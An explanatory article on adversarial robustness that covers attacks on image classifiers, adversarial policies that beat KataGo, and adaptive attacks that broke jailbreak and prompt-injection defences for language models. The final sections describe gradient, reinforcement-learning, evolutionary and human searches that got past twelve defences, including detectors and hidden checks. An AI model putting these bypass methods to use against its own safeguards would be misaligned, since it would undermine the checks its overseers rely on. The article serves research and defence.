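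*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's *adversarial bugs* and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The name seems apt because training the same network again would probably produce different blind spots, whereas non-robust features come from the photographs and would reappear.

It is also uncertain how well people can recognise the patterns that classifiers use. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) calculated alterations of the same image against many networks and averaged them. The noise peculiar to each network largely cancelled, and recognisable shapes appeared, including frogs. At least some of what looks like noise in a single alteration may be a faint image of the class that the network wrongly chooses.

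### Too many features in too little space

A rival explanation attributes these errors to how networks store what they have learned. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature such as "has fur" corresponds to a direction in that space. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third must overlap with at least one of them. Networks generally need far more features than they have dimensions, so they use directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this *superposition*.

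Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i in an image and vᵢ its direction. When the network reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

The sum is interference from the other features, and it usually stays small because a normal photograph activates few of them. But suppose "frog" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. An attacker who raises all 200 by 0.1 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "frog", as much as a real frog might. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but interference also explains why unrelated details affect the answer.

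Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks that represented more features were generally easier to attack, and training a network to resist attacks made it represent fewer. In a real image classifier, adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features in the last layer as ordinary images.

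Nobody can yet increase or decrease superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure how much of the problem it causes there. They also interpret Ilyas's result to mean that the alterations contain overlapping combinations of useful features, but they didn't run an experiment to distinguish this interpretation from the original one.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for superposition, and against it as a complete explanation, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In an artificial task, they used the overlaps between features to calculate which alteration should work best, and a gradient attack found alterations that closely matched their prediction. When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep every class separate, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Superposition also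 explains why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data forced networks to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement open.

The results for image classifiers were less clear. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in a network's final layer to predict how an attack on CIFAR-10 photographs would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. When they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the more accurate network, so overlap in the final layer can't have been the main reason. Overlap in earlier layers might have been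 the reason, but they measured only the final layer.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. This is compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since a pattern can predict the label and also overlap with others inside the network. If overlap is the main cause, a larger network could keep its useful patterns and resist attacks, but if the patterns themselves are fragile, making a classifier of any size robust means giving some of them up. The evidence for useful fragile patterns is currently stronger, because it comes from real photographs and the harder version of the experiment rules out the most obvious alternative.

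### Training against attacks

The most widely used defence is *adversarial training*, which means training a model on attacks found against it. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, and δ is a change to the image that moves no colour value by more than ε. In each round of training, the program first attacks its current classifier, usually with about ten steps of projected gradient descent on each image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images, which keep their correct labels. Because the weights have changed, the program computes new attacks in the next round.

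In an early version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of digits altered to fool it, which cut its errors on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead, the errors stayed between 86% and 91%. Random changes mostly cancel in the network's weighted sums, so they give it almost nothing to learn from.

Adversarial training requires more computation and reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation. The loss of accuracy is what one would expect from Ilyas's account, since the method stops a classifier from relying on patterns that are useful but fragile.

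Making a classifier robust doesn't always reduce its accuracy. Adversarial training reduced the error rate of Goodfellow's digit classifier on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial task for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an accurate and fragile one. On photographs, however, the loss of accuracy has been large and persistent.

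### How robust the best classifiers are

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, the attacks can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range, or about 3%. An early copy of the ranking lists an ordinary classifier with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 0.00% under attack. The adversarially trained model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scored 87.14% and 44.04%, respectively.

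The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the July 2026 survey by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reaches 75.28% under the same limit and 93.6% on unaltered photographs. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%, so the defended model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Bunzel also compared each robust model in the ranking with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design:

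| Photographs | Largest change allowed | Average accuracy, unaltered | Average accuracy under attack | Average accuracy lost on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (98 models) | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (38 models) | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (30 models) | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The averages include old and weak models. For about half of the models, Bunzel knew of no ordinary version with exactly the same design, so Bunzel used a closely related one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, falls to 14 points, and the losses on the other two datasets hardly change.

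Accuracy measured under attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it, and many defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Some methods instead prove that no change within the allowed size can alter the classifier's answer.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to estimate the limits of adversarial training. They trained classifiers of many sizes on varying amounts of synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. Their best model learned from 300 million images and reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. According to the formula, robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing is used. Matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics chips then available. That is up to a billion times as much computing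 as their largest training run used, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their data. But the record has risen by little more than a point since, which fits their view that larger models alone won't solve the problem.

Researchers estimated human performance by showing people the attacked images that had fooled their best model. People disagreed with the official label often enough to put human accuracy at about 90%. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and changing every colour value by the permitted limit of 8/255 can make a blurry horse stop looking like a horse. The classifier's "error" may therefore be a reasonable answer for roughly a tenth of the attacked images, and it is slightly wrong to require that the label stay the same after every change within the limit.

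The comparison with people is also limited, because the study was small and the attacks used the gradients of a neural network, which nobody can calculate for a human brain. People scored 90% against changes chosen to fool a machine, and they might score lower if the changes were chosen with the same precision to fool them.

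## Why Go programs trained by playing themselves lose to weak opponents

A program that learns Go by playing against itself faces an opponent throughout training, unlike an ordinary classifier. When it makes a mistake that its opponent can exploit, it tends to lose, and training makes that mistake less likely. The best of these programs play far better than any human. But researchers have trained opponents that beat them in most games, even though some of these opponents lose to amateurs.

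### How self-play works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 lines. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *self-play*, a program learns by playing against itself. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network rates each possible move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo uses these ratings and estimates to search through possible continuations before it moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. Training then adjusts the network so that its ratings match the search results more closely and its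 estimates match the final result of the game more closely. The improved network plays the next games.

### A strategy can break even against itself and still lose

Every program wins half its games against an identical copy, so that score reveals nothing about its weaknesses. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and the loser of each game pays the winner one point. He breaks even against somebody with the same habits, but an opponent who knows the habits can do better:

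| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 40% | 30% | 0.1 |
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

The *exploitability* of a strategy s is how much the best possible reply gains against it:

exploitability of s = (the maximum, over all replies r, of r's average gain against s) − v

Here v is what the replying player would gain if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors v is zero, so this player's exploitability is 0.1. A player who chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. "Always paper", the best reply to this player's flawed strategy, has an exploitability of 1 because scissors beats it every time. The best reply to a slightly flawed strategy can therefore lose badly to other opponents.

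In theory, self-play can remove exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest version cycles forever through the three moves. If it instead replies to the average of all its past versions, that average approaches playing each move a third of the time. The proof that this method removes exploitability covers any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but it assumes that the learner finds the best reply every time. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so no program can always find the best reply or calculate its own exploitability. A loss to a particular opponent gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a program is.

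### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to find such weaknesses. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could submit positions to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't read the network's weights, which stayed the same while the adversary learned.

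The adversary started with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. At first it would have lost nearly every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they switched to later versions that searched more.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. Human players would agree that those stones were dead, but under the scoring rules that KataGo used, they stopped the area from counting until KataGo captured them. KataGo passed before capturing them, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended with the adversary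 ahead. When the researchers prohibited KataGo from passing while the result could still change, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Training a second adversary against the repaired version of KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day's work for one V100 graphics card). That is about 14% of the computing originally estimated for training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the repaired version and 97.3% against the standard one, with KataGo playing at 4,096 visits, a setting at which it is already much stronger than the best human players.

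If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97.3% win rate is an average gain of about 0.95 per game. When the players take each colour equally often, v is zero, so KataGo's exploitability is close to the maximum of 1. More search helped only a little. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

### Capturing a ring

The second adversary places a small group of stones where KataGo will surround it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it at once, which decides the game. Wang and colleagues call this a *cyclic* attack. KataGo could save its ring by capturing the small group inside first, as an amateur would. But it typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

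The adversary loses to amateurs, so it resembles a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses paper. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player this weak should have won almost no games.

People can use the attack too. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since beaten several programs in the same way. Many people had practised against KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

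### Training KataGo on the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting one in 1,250 self-play games from a position with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

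Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the same defence after it had run for longer. The original adversary never beat the December 2023 version of KataGo. An adapted adversary won about 91% of games when KataGo searched relatively little, 65% at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536. It still used a cyclic attack, only slightly changed in shape.

Researchers also found a different weakness, which they called the "gift" attack. Go forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a place where KataGo needlessly adds a second stone to a lone one. The adversary then captures both. KataGo would normally retake one stone, but this would return the board to the position before the gift, so the rule forbids it. The adversary uses the extra turn to complete a second eye and save a group that should have died.

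In a game published on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. From move 206, it made several harmless gifts, then disastrous ones at moves 344 and 366. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids. But the rule rarely affects which move is best, so self-play gives the network little training in recognizing when it does.

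Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the adapted cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary for 293 GPU-days. It made larger rings and beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

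Wu had made attack positions only a small share of KataGo's training, because he also wanted to preserve its ordinary strength. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues went further and trained the 2022 version of KataGo with 18% of its games played against the latest adversary. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. They did this nine times.

The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But a ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two more adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% and 91% at 512 visits. All of them used cyclic attacks. The defence also made KataGo weaker in normal play. The undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the defended version when both used 4,096 visits.

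The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and an adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

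The table shows the resources each attack used, with figures from Tseng and colleagues and, for the first two attacks, from Wang and colleagues. If an adversary's training started from an earlier adversary, its share of computing includes that earlier training.

| Program attacked | Attack | New training, GPU-days | All training, as a share of the target's | Attack's win rate (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
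| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 2,223 | 10% | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 1,155 | 13% | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Adapted cyclic | 1,098 | 13% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 293 | 9% | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 1,005 | 26% | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
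| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic, from an early adversary | 1,237 | 5% | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic, from the original adversary | 211 | 9% | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 409 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, which explains the 467%. The experiment is good evidence about the type of network but gives little evidence of how much compute someone would need to attack a fully trained transformer.

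### What the defences improved

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. It lost 72% of games at ten million visits without them, but between 27% and 56% with them, even at 65,536 visits, which is about 1/150 as much search. The gift attack and the two new attacks on the nine-round version worked only when KataGo searched relatively little.

People also found some of the newer attacks harder to copy. The Go expert needed more than 20 attempts to win with the adapted cyclic attack against the December 2023 version. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The larger ring was easier, and he won with it on his third attempt at 4,096 visits.

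However, a failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. One of the new attacks on the nine-round version levelled off at a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits, even though the ninth adversary was already winning 59% of games against the same version at that number of visits.

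The May 2024 attack took 293 GPU-days of new training, compared with 1,098 for the cyclic attack on the December version. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a slow training schedule and an unlucky choice of shape in the earlier attack, so the falling training figures in the table don't show that KataGo became easier to attack either. The larger ring also won more games against the December version, 35% at 65,536 visits compared with 27% for the earlier attack.

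Stopping a known attack took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, improving KataGo took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. A defender who uses this method has to train the adversaries as well, whereas an outsider needs only one attack that the defender hasn't found.

Tseng and colleagues also wanted a program that was *human-robust*, meaning that there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur could have saved the ring or declined to make the gift.

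### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Self-play may explain these losses because both players use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the search will give a low value to moves that attack or defend it. The ring then survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the rating. An adversary trained only to beat KataGo doesn't start with this mistaken rating. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since all the affected programs had learned in a similar way.

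However, a network trained without self-play can have the same weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. When it played the original adversary from positions that already contained a ring, the adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of 720 games. The network was probably much weaker than KataGo, so it may have lost some of those games for ordinary reasons. Still, the result suggests that the main problem is that rings rarely appear in the training games, whether humans or programs play them.

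Another explanation is that the weakness comes from using convolutional networks. Wu suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. A reader of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* also suspected convolutions, and thought that further training might only move the weakness around. The vision transformer is evidence against this explanation, since it misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards.

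The type of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. When Ju and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers, the original adversary's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. But they don't report training a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo lost to an adapted adversary after it had learned to beat the original one.

KataGo still had the weakness after training on rings for more than a year, so rarity alone can't explain it. Training on some rings seems not to have taught it to handle others. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries varied the size of the ring, its position, and the shape of the group inside. A person can defend against all these variations in the same way, but each new one beat a version of KataGo that had learned to handle the previous ones. Rings can also differ in whether they have an eye and in how many moves it takes to capture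 them, so there are far too many combinations for nine adversaries to cover.

Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The network's internal values were similar up to the 25th layer, but a few differed sharply in the 26th. Training on cyclic attacks changed many of the same values. These results show roughly where the network handles rings, but not what rule it applies to them.

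The best-supported account combines the two causes. KataGo misjudges rings because its training games rarely include them, and training on attacks doesn't fix this because the network learns particular kinds of ring instead of the general rule. This weakness isn't inherent to Go, since a perfect player would be both the strongest and impossible to exploit, whereas a hardened image classifier may have to give up patterns that help it label ordinary photographs.

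### Newer programs and other games

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They didn't test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo started releasing that same month, because their attack software would have needed changes. Volunteers were still contributing to KataGo's training in June 2025, according to the project's news page. We therefore can't infer from the published win rates how today's KataGo would do against a new adversary.

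Other training methods try to reduce exploitability more directly. Some train a population of players with different strategies, so that each faces more than copies of itself. Another, *counterfactual regret minimisation*, repeatedly shifts a strategy towards choices that would have done better in earlier games, and has produced programs that beat professional poker players. It is hard to use in games with a very large number of positions, but related methods have worked in Stratego, whose tree of possible games is 10^175 times larger than Go's. Both Go studies suggest trying such methods, but neither tested them against cyclic attacks.

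Methods that find attacks with less computing could help defenders too, since finding attacks took most of the computing in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which a trained program plays badly, without training an adversary. It looks for many different failures, whereas the Go adversaries tended to converge on one kind of attack and refine it.

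Research on smaller games suggests that the problem isn't limited to Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs trained by self-play, mostly in simplified forms of poker, while an adversary removed some of their available moves. In one family of poker games, removing moves chosen by the adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. The programs didn't recover with further training. These results show that the programs' strategies are fragile, but they don't show that an ordinary opponent could beat them, because a Go opponent can't take away legal moves.

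## Why defences pass fixed tests and fail against new attacks

The researchers who beat KataGo kept each version of it fixed while they trained an adversary against it. Attacks on real products usually happen in the same order. A company designs, tests and releases a defence, and an attacker can then study it for weeks. An *adaptive attack* is designed or trained against the particular defence it faces. Many defences that stopped nearly every attack in their designers' tests have failed against adaptive attacks.

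### What a fixed test leaves out

Let L(d, a) be the damage that attack a does to a system with defence d. Designers test d on a fixed set of attacks S, often ones that worked on earlier systems. The threat model allows a much larger set A, which contains S. The test measures the average damage over S, but an attacker looks for the most damaging attack in A. The difference is

gap(d) = [the maximum of L(d, a) over A] − [the average of L(d, a) over S]

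Choosing a defence by its test score can widen this gap. Suppose a team tries 1,000 filters on a test set of ten attacks, and each filter has an even chance of blocking any given attack. A filter has a 1 in 1,024 chance of blocking all ten, so the team has a 62% chance of finding at least one that does. If it finds one, it can report an *attack success rate* (the share of attempts that achieve their goal) of 0%.

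Selecting this filter improved the score without making the system any safer, because the filter still lets through half of all other attacks. An attacker who keeps inventing new ones will need two tries on average. If a successful attack does damage 1 and a failed one does 0, a typical filter has a gap of 0.5, and the chosen filter has a gap of 1.

Designers rarely choose defences at random. They study the attacks in S and build defences against them, which raises the score faster but may do nothing to stop the other attacks in A. The score is a proxy for security, and selecting on a proxy can mislead people even when nobody is attacking.

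### How hidden gradients made weak defences look strong

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can pass a test by making the gradient useless, even if just as many small changes to an image still fool the classifier.

A filter might round every colour value to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the image. Both 0.32 and 0.33 become 0.3, so a tiny change has no effect, the gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress. But a larger change still reaches the classifier, since 0.36 becomes 0.4, and the classifier is as easy to fool as before. An attacker can get a usable gradient by running the real filter when calculating the classifier's answer, but treating the filter as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient. The resulting directions are slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.

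Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed this method and two others in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Some defences change the image at random, which makes each gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes. Others pass the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. For these defences, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

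Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were said to resist an attacker who knew the classifier's weights and how the defence worked. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. Under attack, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, and two others fell to 5% and 9%. The other two defences used adversarial training and kept 47% and 15% accuracy, although the 15% was measured with changes to the input only half as large as those used on the other.

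Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. For example, an attack that takes one step shouldn't beat one that takes many, and an attacker who can read the weights shouldn't do worse than one who can't. If there is no limit on the size of the change, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that other researchers nevertheless began to treat it as a sufficient test, which made it another fixed test that a weak defence could pass.

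Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2018 study, showed a more basic oversight in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He took a defence from a top security conference, with a classifier that was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, though an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

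### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

The obvious remedy was for designers to attack their own defences adaptively. Hardly any did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and found successful attacks on all of them. Most of the defences added no robustness. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the thirteenth didn't reply.

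Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random. But they chose before knowing which defences would fail, and they reported every result.

The designers of almost all these defences had run adaptive tests. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't measure success properly, so even a perfect search could have failed. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques. When gradients didn't help, an attack could sometimes succeed using only the scores the classifier returned when queried.

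Several teams combined their defence with adversarial training and got a less robust model than adversarial training alone would have produced. The attacks they used in training were too weak to find the model's errors, so the model didn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This makes testing slow. It also makes it awkward for designers to test their own defences, since the person trying hardest to break a defence should ideally not want it to work.

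### Twelve defences for language models

When researchers began defending language models against *jailbreaks* and *prompt injections*, many went back to fixed tests, often published collections of attacks that had worked on older models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf, such as an email.

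*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences. The original evaluations of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and also published the study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

The study used four kinds of search. Each proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the promising inputs to propose more. Gradient methods calculate which words to change. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour attacks that score well. An evolutionary search keeps a varied pool of attacks and uses a language model to rewrite them. The fourth search was a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

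| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching; RPO | Above 95%; above 95%; 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers; StruQ; MetaSecAlign | 100%; 100%; 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor; PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% |
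| Uses a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel; MELON | Bypassed in every case; 95% |

The same defences did far better against fixed attacks. On a standard set of simulated office tasks, these attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same tasks.

Attacks on MELON provide a rare measurement of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same action both times. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this check and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but trial and error was usually enough for the attack to succeed.

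In the tests, the search also received each detector's confidence score, which showed when a failed attempt had come close. The leaky login form similarly revealed when an attacker's guess was partly right. A product that returned only "blocked" or "allowed" would reveal less.

People did better than the programs. They beat all 40 challenges in the competition, and they beat 100% of a selected group of tasks, compared with 69% for the evolutionary search. But a task counted as beaten if any of the competitors managed it, so the 100% doesn't show that a typical competitor was better than the search.

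Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. They don't give figures for this, but one would expect it if designers had fitted their defences to those tests. The defences can't be ranked by the rates in the table, because the tests and attacks varied.

It can be difficult to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Judging whether a page of text is harmful is harder than checking a classifier's label, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that a defence could use the same judge internally and block whatever the judge labels unsafe. The defence would then get a perfect score even if it let through harmful text that the judge failed to recognise.

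### What changes when the attacker can try again

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much a test misses if it stops after the first attempt. They wrote 21 tasks, such as keeping a password secret or assessing a paper without accepting forged instructions. One language model attacked and another defended, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker could read the defender's earlier replies, but the defender began each round with no memory of the previous ones, as if in a new session. Three models played both roles, in 945 battles.

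| Defending model | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and the abstract on the conference's website gives slightly higher 15-round rates, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

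These figures alone don't show that the attackers learned anything. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 15 independent tries about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's result. A separate experiment on three tasks provides better evidence of learning. Attackers that could read their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without that history won none of 36, although they also had 15 tries. The sample is small, but such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

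Jain and colleagues also saved the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them. The inputs worked again on the model they came from in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A set of attacks collected from one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is.

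The attackers' success rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. In another experiment on three tasks, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender could remember earlier rounds. The models only produced text and had no real tools, so these rates don't measure how often attacks would succeed on a working product.

### Why hardening can leave other weaknesses

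A defence can lower the average success rate of attacks but barely protect the tasks where they work best, and an attacker who can choose the task will choose one of those. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defending model to trust its original instructions over later additions that contradicted them. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. On two tasks that involved forged authority, they fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero. But they stayed at 18 out of 45 on the password task and, judging from the totals, fell only from 33 to 28 on the task where attacks had succeeded most often.

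The paragraph didn't make the password task any worse. But when a designer has a limited budget, protecting one place can leave another less protected. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied this trade-off in the late 1990s using an idealised forest. Each square of a grid holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The designer wants as many trees as possible to survive.

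If trees are placed at random, they start to connect across the whole forest once they fill about 59% of the squares, so a denser forest can lose most of its trees to one spark. Carlson and Doyle instead used a program that placed each new tree where it would most increase the expected number of trees left after a fire. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, over 90% of the squares still held a tree after a fire, on average. The program left firebreaks around small clusters where sparks were likely and allowed large clusters where sparks were rare.

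Suppose a forest has a northern half and a southern half with 600 trees each, and nine in ten sparks land in the north. A firebreak separates the halves, and the owner can afford six more. Putting five in the north and one in the south creates six northern blocks of 100 trees and two southern blocks of 300. Putting three in each half creates eight blocks of 150.

| Layout | Trees lost on average, sparks as expected | Trees lost on average, sparks equally likely in each half | Trees lost if an arsonist chooses the place |
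|---|---|---|---|
| Five firebreaks north, one south | 120 | 200 | 300 |
| Three in each half | 150 | 150 | 150 |

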